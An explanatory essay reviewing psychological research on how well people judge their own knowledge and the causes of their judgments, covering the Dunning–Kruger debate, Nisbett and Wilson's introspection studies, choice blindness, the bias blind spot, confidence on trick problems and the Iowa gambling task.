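A survey of 2,043 hospital visitors comes very close to the made-up example. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claessens and colleagues gave the visitors a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtracting the quiz score from that constant rating produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern. However, the visitors also said how certain they were of each answer, and the worst performers were considerably less certain than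 the best.

### Tests that try to separate the two

If low ability impairs self-assessment, less able people's self-ratings should scatter more widely around the truth, and self-ratings should follow actual ability less closely at the bottom of the range than at the top. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for both patterns in 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test, and found neither. The scatter did not differ significantly with ability, and the relation between self-rated intelligence and test scores was essentially a straight line.

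Hiller (2023) suggests in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that the scoring may have hidden the effect. Participants placed themselves in one of 25 columns, from low to high intelligence, and the experimenters converted the columns into IQ points in steps of five. Column 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. But someone who ticks column 20 of 25 more likely means that she is smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. The conversion therefore shrinks overestimates among low scorers and inflates them among high scorers. Hiller concedes that he is guessing what participants meant and has not shown that the result would change. Still, whether a relation is a straight line depends on the units, so this null result is weaker evidence against the effect than it appears.

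Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, repeated the grammar and logic studies online with about 3,500 people each. They compared two versions of a model in which a person starts with a belief about her ability, judges whether each of her answers was right, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Her judgments of single answers are wrong with probability ε, where 0 is perfect self-knowledge and 0.5 is a coin toss. In one version, ε is the same for everyone. In the other, it falls as the score rises:

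ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

In both versions, low scorers overestimate how well they did because the starting belief pulls every estimate toward the middle. The second version fit the data better on both tests. In the best fit for grammar, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 0.5 to 0.35.

With so many participants, the statistical evidence for the second version was overwhelming, but letting ε vary reduced the squared error of the predictions by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Jansen and colleagues also inferred ε from a single estimate of the total score and never asked people about individual answers.

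McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 students and graduates solve visual reasoning puzzles by choosing between two solutions to each. The first 48 puzzles served only to measure skill. On the next 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their overall performance. The less skilled overestimated themselves more, even though measuring skill on separate puzzles removed most of the effect of luck.

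The researchers used the confidence ratings to calculate meta-*d*′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It was lower in poor performers, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. But the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ had no clear relation to performance. Poor performers had less information about the puzzles but used it about as well as anyone else. They were also less confident than good performers. The researchers estimated that the performance score accounted for the overrating, and that differences in self-monitoring slightly reduced it.

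The weakest participants did little better than chance, yet their average confidence was about 2.3, near the middle of the four-point scale. McIntosh and colleagues argue that 2.3 may be how people express doubt on this scale, since the best participants gave similar ratings to the puzzles they got wrong. That is plausible, but the ratings can't show whether it is correct because the points on the scale had no stated probabilities.

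Both studies found that people who know less are worse at telling which of their answers are right, but they disagree about whether this causes people to overrate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues have the better evidence on this question because they measured confidence in each answer. Their later study of 537 British adults supports the same conclusion. Confidence rose with knowledge of biology and probability, but it should have fallen if the people who knew least were the overconfident ones.

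Some of the new evidence is consistent with the dual burden. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in a conference poster titled *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, report that among 383 undergraduates taking an English test, low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. By contrast, researchers in a study announced by the University of Bath allowed for chance in both the scores and the predictions, and concluded that the most able people are the most overconfident. Because a change of statistical model can reverse the result, a single overall self-estimate is probably a poor measure of insight.

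### Wrong rules and missing rules

The card experiment is the hardest of the original results to dismiss, because regression to the mean cannot explain why ten minutes of training changed people's minds about answers they had already given. However, untrained students in the bottom quarter correctly judged only 3.5 of their 10 answers as right or wrong. A lack of information alone should not produce a score that low, since tossing a coin would have averaged 5.

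The usual mistake on this task suggests why. Shown A, 7, B and 4 and the rule about vowels and odd numbers, many people turn over A and 7, the cards that the rule mentions. The right choice is A and 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Someone who makes this mistake is applying a clear rule consistently, so rechecking will not help her, just as it would not have helped the people who overlooked a matching picture in Niessen and colleagues' experiment.

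McIntosh and colleagues allow for this exception. They expect low competence to go with high confidence when people systematically follow a wrong rule, but not when they merely have weak information. People have more chances to learn wrong rules in grammar and spelling than in abstract puzzles, which might explain why the English test and the puzzles gave different results. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the first step of the dual-burden argument still holds for the cases the argument describes best.

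### Judging knowledge by its cues

People who cannot recall an answer still have some sense of whether they know it. In 1965, the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and, whenever they could not recall an answer, asked whether they felt they would recognize it. This "feeling of knowing" was often wrong, but on a later multiple-choice test people chose the right answer more often for questions that had produced the feeling than for questions that had not.

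Asher Koriat argued in 1993 that people infer that they know something from how much comes to mind and how easily. He rejected the explanation that the mind can check whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. He had people memorize nonsense strings of four letters, recall as many letters as they could, and rate their chances of recognizing the whole string. People gave higher ratings when they recalled more letters, and it made little difference whether the letters were correct. The ratings still predicted recognition, because most of the letters people recalled were correct.

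This fits the inferential view of self-knowledge, which predicts when people will go wrong. When asked for the capital of Australia, many people think of Sydney at once, and they are confident because the answer came quickly and easily. Koriat later found that when most people choose the same wrong answer to a question, they tend to be more confident than the few who choose the right one. Confidence followed the popularity of an answer, so it is a good guide to accuracy only when the majority is right.

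Familiarity with the question can mislead people too. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter gave people arithmetic problems and about a second to decide whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. After practicing with a pair of numbers, people often chose to recall the answer to a new problem that used the same pair with a different operation, even though they had never seen that answer. They mistook recognizing the numbers for knowing the answer.

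In a 2005 study, Koriat and Robert Bjork found a similar error in learning. People studied pairs of words and predicted whether they would remember the second when shown the first. They were overconfident about pairs like "cat–kitten", which look obviously related together, even though "cat" alone more readily brings "dog" to mind. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites this work in arguing that students may highly rate AI tutors whose smooth, immediate answers teach them little, because the ease feels like understanding.

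### When explaining exposes the gap

People seem especially likely to overestimate their knowledge of how things work. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

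Being asked to demonstrate knowledge might make anyone more modest, so the researchers tried the same procedure with other kinds of knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge fell much less, or not at all, for capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking cookies. People can judge such knowledge fairly well because they can check, for example, whether the name of a capital comes to mind. With a zipper, a person can picture the slider and the teeth and has used one thousands of times, but may never have had to explain what makes the teeth lock. Overconfidence was greatest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, as one would expect if people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) credits Chromik and colleagues with finding the illusion more recently in people who thought they understood explanations of an AI system.

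Putting a thought into words therefore reveals some errors, depending on what people are asked to say. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that people rated their understanding of a political policy lower after trying to explain how it would work. Listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not lower their ratings. People can list reasons without reaching a step they cannot explain.

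People also notice a problem in their own explanation only if it breaks down somewhere. Many people believe that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and they can explain this without getting stuck. Doing so would probably leave them as confident as before. A friend who knows that January is summer in Australia could find the mistake in the same explanation.

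## Can people tell what led them to a wrong judgment?

When her friend pointed out the wrong total on the restaurant bill, the diner immediately gave a false explanation for it. Psychologists disagree about how typical she is. Some think people never observe the causes of their judgments and only guess at them, usually without realizing it. Others think people often do know the causes, and that the best-known experiments asked about them in the wrong way or too late.

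### Products without processes

The guessing view comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have access to the products of their thinking but little or no access to the processes behind them. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls it immediately, but if asked how she found it, she can only say that it came to her. Nisbett and Wilson thought that judging, choosing and solving problems work the same way. But people explaining a choice usually give reasons rather than saying that it just came to them, so the view also has to explain where those reasons come from.

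The most famous evidence comes from a failed attempt to study the influence of smell. In a supposed consumer survey, 52 passersby examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When 378 people judged a display of four different nightgowns, they also favored those on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

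Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them said that the hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. Before the real hint, some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a clue he knew to be useless. All of them credited the useless clue and denied that the real one had helped. So even the people who correctly named the hint may have been guessing.

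*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the case closest to an ordinary wrong judgment. Each student watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who spoke English with a European accent and was warm in one interview and cold in the other. His looks and accent were the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

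People also blame things that made no difference. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than students who watched in quiet, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a judgment by picking the most plausible cause from their theory of what usually leads to such judgments. Noise is a plausible reason for disliking a film, but position on a table is not a plausible reason for liking stockings. Their account predicts that people will be right whenever the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will name the correct cause, as would anyone else who heard the story.

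### The observers who knew as much

Because correct reports can come from general theories, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with the guesses of outside observers. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counselor job. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as very attractive, whether it gave her a superb academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each factor had influenced each rating. The observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

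The table gives the correlations between the average answers of each group and between the readers' answers and the true effects.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the true effects. For the other judgments, the readers and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories, and proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

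Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published the best-known reply in 1978. They objected, among other things, that the comparison used averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the coffee spill makes half of the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, and every reader correctly reports how it affected them. The average effect and the average report are both zero. An observer who guesses that the spill makes no difference will match the average report, although she is wrong about every reader.

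That is a good reason not to infer from the matching averages that readers had no inside knowledge. It does not explain why their reports were so far off for three of the judgments, because if every reader had been right, the averages would have been right too. But each of those correlations rests on only five factors, so an observed value of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.94 and 0.79. The experiment behind the article's strongest claim is therefore fairly weak evidence about how inaccurate people are.

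Smith and Miller also objected that participants could not have known the answers to the questions they were asked. Like the diner who saw the expensive wine, a reader who gives the applicant a 5 for likability after reading about the coffee spill cannot tell whether she would otherwise have given a 4. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that skeptical readings of the stockings study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. This defends introspection by narrowing its scope, but people remain just as ignorant of what influenced them.

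Ben Newell and David Shanks raised another problem with the stocking study in 2014, arguing that people may not have based their decisions on position. Someone who inspects the pairs from left to right, and switches to the current pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best one so far, will end up with the last of four identical pairs. She chose by comparing quality, so she is right to say that position was not her reason. Nisbett and Wilson had already suggested that shoppers' habit of holding off on early items might explain the effect. They also acknowledged that people might deny the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Maier's finding is harder to explain away, because people credited a useless clue and rejected the one that had helped them.

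### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The experiments of the 1970s could show only that the reasons a group gave did not fit the group's behavior. The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to detect when individuals gave reasons that could not be true. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had been cited very widely but had not led to an experimental program.

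In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even counting everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different, but they were more likely to notice when they had unlimited time to choose.

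The participants who missed the swap explained their choice as readily as usual. Some reasons mentioned features that only the photograph in their hand had, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blond. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of an unsmiling woman praised her smile. Independent raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally certain, detailed and emotional with or without one. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. They raise the possibility that people also confabulate their explanations on ordinary trials, in which case true reports would be the exception and would need proof.

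Swapping the photograph a person chose for another shows that she can invent a reason for her choice within seconds and not know it. This is enough to make a sincere, detailed explanation poor evidence of what caused a judgment. The experiment does not establish that people also invent reasons on ordinary trials. They could remember their real reason on those trials and make one up only when the photograph in front of them does not fit any reason they remember. Both explanations could sound equally confident, because the speaker believes both.

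Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, or doubted their own memory because they trusted the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Key-pressing tasks have a similar problem, since people can notice an error but be unwilling to report it. But trust cannot be the only explanation, since a person who merely went along with the experimenter would have no need to praise the dark hair.

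Choice blindness occurs in financial decisions as well as with faces. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville had 100 people choose between pensions, and the participants detected at most 37.2% of the manipulated trials. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected the outcome they wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it through an incorrect action. Like the typists who took the blame for errors the computer had inserted, they judged by whichever evidence seemed most trustworthy at the time.

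### What a guided interview brings back

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about their own thinking. They wrote that showing this would require interrupting people mid-thought, warning them in advance to pay attention to how they think, or coaching them in introspection. Later researchers have tried versions of all three.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students and interviewed each student about one of the three swapped choices. The photograph lay face down during the interview. The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of seeing the two faces and describe what they looked at, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why, because that question invites justifications. After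 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the photograph over.

Students detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview (20 of 25), compared with 33% without one (16 of 48). Only 8 of the 25 students objected as soon as they saw the photograph, against 5 of 48 without an interview. The totals also include students who said they had noticed nothing but later picked out the swapped picture. Detection was still higher after an interview (68% against 19%) if one counts only the students who objected at once or who clearly identified the picture unprompted when the experimenters revealed the trick.

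The interviewer had performed the swap and hoped that the student would detect it. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts to make sure that no question described the original face, but transcripts do not record nonverbal cues such as an encouraging look. They argue that keeping the interviewer unaware of the swap would have made little sense, since the interview is supposed to help people detect the truth. A separate interviewer who did not know about the swap would still have been useful, because any detections prompted by the interviewer's cues rather than the student's own memory would inflate the effect.

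At most, the students showed that they could remember which face they had chosen, not that they knew why they had chosen it. In the interviews they described zooming in on a mouth, or imagining how a woman would react to a greeting, and these may well be true accounts of what they did. But the experimenters did not control what made a face attractive to anyone, so they could not check these reasons. The interviews do count against the more pessimistic reading of choice blindness, that people can recover almost nothing about their original choice.

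### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon offered an explanation in 1980 of why some reports should be better than others. People can say what they are attending to at the moment, because that information is in short-term memory, the small store of things a person has in mind at once. If someone asks them later for their reasons, the information may have gone, or they may never have attended to it. They then do what Nisbett and Wilson described and fill in a plausible answer from general knowledge. Ericsson and Simon concluded that researchers should record people thinking aloud during a task, or ask immediately afterwards what they remember thinking, and should not ask them to account for their behavior. (Speaking can itself affect performance, especially when people have to explain themselves.)

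If the diner had added up the bill aloud, a recording would contain the words "twenty-one, write one, carry one", and anyone could hear where she went wrong. She would not need any insight into her mind to make this recording. By contrast, her later remark about misreading the 27 was an explanation after the fact, which she could give without remembering anything.

Nisbett and Wilson would not accept the recording as a report of a process. They wrote about a psychology professor in Maier's experiment who said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees as the solution came to him. They granted that he may have had this image and that it may have helped, but they considered it an intermediate result, not the process that solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon agreed that when something comes to mind by direct recognition, only the result is available. The two sides therefore disagree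 less about the facts than about what to call a process. Intermediate results are usually enough to find an error in a sum. They help much less with the halo effect, because a student who finds the cold teacher's accent ugly may have no thought that connects the teacher's manner with his accent.

### Knowing what mattered to you

In many everyday choices, people weigh several things that they know they care about. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether they know how much each one counts. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The standard model of such choices adds up the attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

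value of a home = *w*₁ × size + *w*₂ × kitchen + … + *w*₉ × traffic

A person who cares mostly about size has a large *w*₁, and someone who dislikes traffic has a negative *w*₉. The researchers estimated how much each attribute had mattered to a person by finding the weights that best predicted her choices, then compared this with what she said. They also allowed for people who simplify the problem, for example by looking at only one attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone uses the full sum, but only 40% of these participants did, so the earlier studies probably underestimated people's self-awareness.

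The average correlation between the weights people said they used and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a third study, in which people chose between real movies, it was 0.57. About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the three correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less good at identifying their method of choosing, which between 35% and 47% described fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for the homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

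Morris and colleagues then compared individual participants with observers, as Smith and Miller had wanted. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants had no such bonus, but their correlations were still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. This counts as awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, and it is also evidence of privileged access.

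It is less clear what the information was. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person may know of a peculiar reaction of his that nobody else knows about, such as a loathing for strangers who slap him on the back, though they thought such cases were rare. Likewise, a participant who has hated traffic for years could report giving it a large negative weight without having observed herself choosing. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this, but found that observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age, race and similar respects. However, people of the same age and background can feel very differently about traffic, so the check does not rule out that participants relied on what they already believed about their own tastes.

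Two features of the study made participants' reports more likely to be accurate. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, one of the conditions Nisbett and Wilson had left untested. They also asked only about attributes that were sensible reasons for renting a home. A participant could report all nine weights correctly without knowing that she also tended to pick whichever home was on the right.

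A study of food choices, by contrast, provides weak evidence that people don't know what influenced their choices most. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that had most influenced their choices, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. However, 27 choices are few for estimating the weights of nine attributes, so some of the mismatches may reflect errors in the estimates rather than in people's self-knowledge.

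### Looking inward for bias

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in 2002 that people see halo effects and similar biases mostly in others, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travelers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants first rated themselves as better than average on various qualities and then read a description of people's tendency to do just that. Most still insisted that their ratings had been accurate.

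Pronin traces the blind spot partly to what she calls the introspection illusion, people's excessive trust in their own introspections. People judge whether others are biased by looking at their behavior, but when they judge themselves, they search their thoughts for a wish to be unfair, find none, and conclude that they were fair. In experiments that Pronin and Matthew Kugler published in 2007, the blind spot persisted even when observers could learn what the other person had been thinking. The observers had the same kind of evidence about that person as he had about himself, but gave it less weight. Participants also stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers after learning how much of judgment is unconscious, as one would expect if trust in introspection had supported the claim.

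A person learns almost nothing from searching their thoughts for a bias if the bias works without a matching thought. Suppose the halo effect influences half of the students who rate the teacher's accent, and 95% of those students find no trace of it in their thoughts, compared with 99% of the unaffected students. A student who finds no trace should then lower her estimate of the probability that she is affected from 50% to only 49%, even though she feels she has checked thoroughly.

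The bias blind spot may not be a failure of self-knowledge. Most people cannot be less biased than the median person, but some are, and a survey does not show which respondents are wrong about themselves. In 2022, David Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations with 1,057 participants. They found a strong blind spot, but the best-supported explanation was that it arises largely from how people interpret the experimental situation. For example, respondents who are first told that psychologists have found a bias in most people have a reason to rate others as biased, but they have learned nothing specific about themselves. If this explanation is right, the surveys exaggerate how much people overestimate their own objectivity, but that would not make searching one's thoughts for bias any more informative.

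Intelligence does not seem to help. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people who did better on tests of thinking ability had a bias blind spot at least as large as everyone else's. These people may well be better at reasoning about a bias once they suspect it, but there is no reason to expect them to be better at noticing a cause that never entered their thoughts.

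The causes people can report are mostly the reasons they had in mind, such as a rule they decided to follow or an attribute they cared about, and the steps they were aware of taking. Even these can be forgotten within minutes or replaced by a better-sounding explanation, as happened with the diner's carried digit. When something changes a judgment without being a reason for it, like a teacher's cold manner or a cord swinging at the edge of attention, people have to infer its influence from their general beliefs about judgments. Nearly all biases are of this second kind, because few people would accept, for example, a teacher's manner as a reason for finding his accent ugly.

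A person's feeling of certainty also doesn't reliably show whether she remembered a cause or inferred it. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would feel most certain when a cause was noticeable and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. In the photograph experiment, people sounded as certain about the faces they had rejected as about the ones they had chosen.

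## Do intuition and bodily feeling catch errors that words miss?

People sometimes feel that an answer is wrong before they can say why. If such feelings are reliable, people can know to recheck an answer even when they cannot explain the mistake. Psychologists have looked for these signals in the doubt that accompanies quick answers to tricky problems and in bodily changes such as sweating before a risky choice. Either signal helps only if it occurs more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

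### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people immediately think of 10 cents. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) explain why this is wrong. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs 110, and the two together cost 120. Writing *b* for the price of the ball gives the right answer:

*b* + (*b* + 100) = 110, so 2*b* = 10 and *b* = 5

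Most adults can check the answer "10 cents" with one addition. So unlike someone who has learned the wrong spelling of a word, a person who gives this answer already has the knowledge to catch her mistake, and she might have some sense that she is wrong as she answers.

The psychologist Wim De Neys, with Rossi and Houdé, tested this in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) by comparing the problem with a version that has no trap. They started from the idea that people replace a hard question with an easier one, here by reading "costs 100 cents more" as "costs 100 cents". Their control problem, about a magazine and a banana, stated the price of the magazine, so the quick answer was correct. According to PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers*, 98% of participants solved the control and only 21% solved the standard problem. Those who fell for the trap were less confident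 in their wrong answer than in their answer to the control.

De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, had already found the same drop in confidence with other problems. One kind describes a group, such as 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and a member who sounds like a doctor. The control version swaps the two numbers. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* adds that people who give the tempting answer also take longer when the description conflicts with the numbers, and that brain regions associated with detecting conflict are more active.

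The results for nurses and doctors have a simpler explanation, though. The description favors "doctor" and the numbers favor "nurse", so anyone who considers both has weaker evidence for "doctor" than when the two agree. They should be less confident even if nothing in their mind checks the answer, as in Fleming and Daw's first-order model. "Doctor" could even be the better answer if the description fits doctors more than 199 times as well as it fits nurses. The bat-and-ball problem is a better test because 10 cents is definitely wrong. But its control has simpler wording, so people might feel less sure of the standard problem just because it is harder to read.

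### How much doubt people feel

A person can be less confident in one answer than in another and still not doubt either. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) asked people in four studies to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. In the last study, 139 students in Lisbon answered ten problems with a trap and ten without. On average, they solved 3.2 of the trap problems and 8.4 of the others. As De Neys and his colleagues would expect, students were less confident in wrong answers to trap problems than in right answers to the others. But their average confidence in those wrong answers was above the midpoint of the scale.

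Mata gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people. The last column of the table gives the share of people who show the difference at all, calculated from *d* by assuming that the differences follow a normal curve.

| Answers compared | *d* | People more confident in the first kind |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers, no trap | 1.29 | 90% |
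| Right and wrong answers, trap | 0.36 | 64% |
| Right answers without a trap and wrong answers with one | 0.70 | 76% |

The 0.70 difference shows that people respond to the trap, but they cannot use it to find their errors because they do not know which problems have traps. To find their errors, they need to feel surer of their right answers to tricky problems than of their wrong ones. That second difference is much smaller, and about a third of people would not show it.

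When students solved a trap problem, they were about as confident as when they solved one without a trap. This is some evidence against the objection that tricky wording alone makes people doubt themselves, though working through the problem may have raised their confidence.

The contrast between 1.29 and 0.36 probably exaggerates the harm done by traps. Errors on the easy control problems were rare, and the people who made them may have known they were confused. Mata's third study made a fairer comparison by using sums that suggest no quick answer, such as finding the price of a piece of fruit when a cake costs $6.71 and the two together cost $8.47. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was then almost the same with a trap (*d* = 0.71) as without one (0.70). Mata still reports that confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on trap problems, but that test included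 only the 15 people who had given both right and wrong answers on both kinds of problem.

Still, people can be very confident in the tempting answers. In the first study, 59 students answered three trap problems and ten general-knowledge questions, and they were as confident in their wrong answers to the trap problems as in their right answers to the quiz. On average, they believed they had solved 2.4 of the three trap problems when they had solved 1.9, yet they underestimated their scores on the quiz, which was similarly difficult.

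Mata also estimated how much each person relied on intuition. The method assumes that people either work the problem out, with probability *C*, or fail to, in which case they follow their intuition with probability *A*. They then solve a share *C* + (1 − *C*)*A* of the problems without traps and get a share (1 − *C*)*A* of those with traps wrong. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *C*:

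*C* = share right without a trap − share wrong with a trap

*A* = share wrong with a trap ÷ (1 − *C*)

The average scores in the last study give a *C* of 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16 and an *A* of 0.68 ÷ 0.84 = 0.81. On trap problems, confidence separated right from wrong answers better in people with a high *C* (a correlation of 0.22) and worse in people with a high *A* (−0.24). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that low confidence is least reliable as a sign of error in the people most drawn to the tempting answer.

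Seeing another possible answer seems to help much more than a vague sense of doubt. Mata describes an earlier experiment in which people who had answered wrongly became much less confident after seeing the correct answer presented as just one possibility. People also became less confident after thinking of answers that others might give. Mata concludes that people are overconfident in the tempting answer largely because no other answer occurs to them.

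### The feeling of rightness

The psychologist Valerie Thompson has studied what makes people stop at their first answer. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the feeling of rightness as how right the first solution that comes to mind feels. They distinguish it from final confidence, which is a person's estimate of how likely her final answer is to be correct, and from the feeling of error, a sense that something went wrong.

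Thompson and her colleagues measured the feeling of rightness by having people answer each problem twice. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt, then took as long as they liked to give a final answer. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer thinking and were more likely to change it. This does not show that the answers they reconsidered were the wrong ones.

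The feeling that an answer is right seems to depend heavily on how easily the answer came. In research summarized in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, answers that people produced fluently felt more right, and people analyzed them less afterwards. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long it took people to enter a response they had already thought of. This changed neither the feeling nor how much they reflected, so the feeling probably depends on how quickly people think of an answer rather than how quickly they enter it.

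The main reason to distrust the feeling as an error detector is that an answer can come easily and still be wrong. Ease misleads people about the capital of Australia, and according to *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014), it may also make biased answers to reasoning problems seem correct. "Ten cents" comes to mind faster than "five cents" and should feel more right, so people will tend not to recheck it. They will instead recheck answers that came slowly, including many right ones. Ease therefore increases both misses and false alarms, in the sense used for faint tones.

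These findings don't contradict De Neys's. An answer can feel right because it came quickly and still feel slightly less right than it would without the trap. Mata's ratings fit this pattern, because confidence in the tempting answers was high but lower than on the control problems. A person who feels 80% sure when she would otherwise have felt 90% sure has registered something, but has little reason to stop and check.

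### Cards, sweat and hunches

A card game called the Iowa gambling task provides the most famous evidence that the body can give a warning before a person knows anything is wrong. Players start with a $2,000 loan in play money and pick 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss.

| Decks | Win on each card | Losses per ten cards | Result per ten cards |
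|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first. One of them pays $100 nine times in a row before a card costs the player $1,250. Players don't know the payoffs or how long the game will last.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues measured people's skin conductance during a card game, looking at the five seconds before each choice. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity slightly better, so a rise in conductance is a sign of arousal. The experimenters also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players all they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

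On average, healthy players expressed a hunch about which decks were risky around the 50th card and could explain it around the 80th. The experimenters reported that even before players had a hunch, they began to avoid decks A and B and to sweat more before choosing from them. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, did neither, and some kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out that they were bad. To explain this, Damasio proposes that emotions learned from past outcomes produce bodily reactions, which he calls somatic markers, that steer people away from bad options, sometimes without their awareness.

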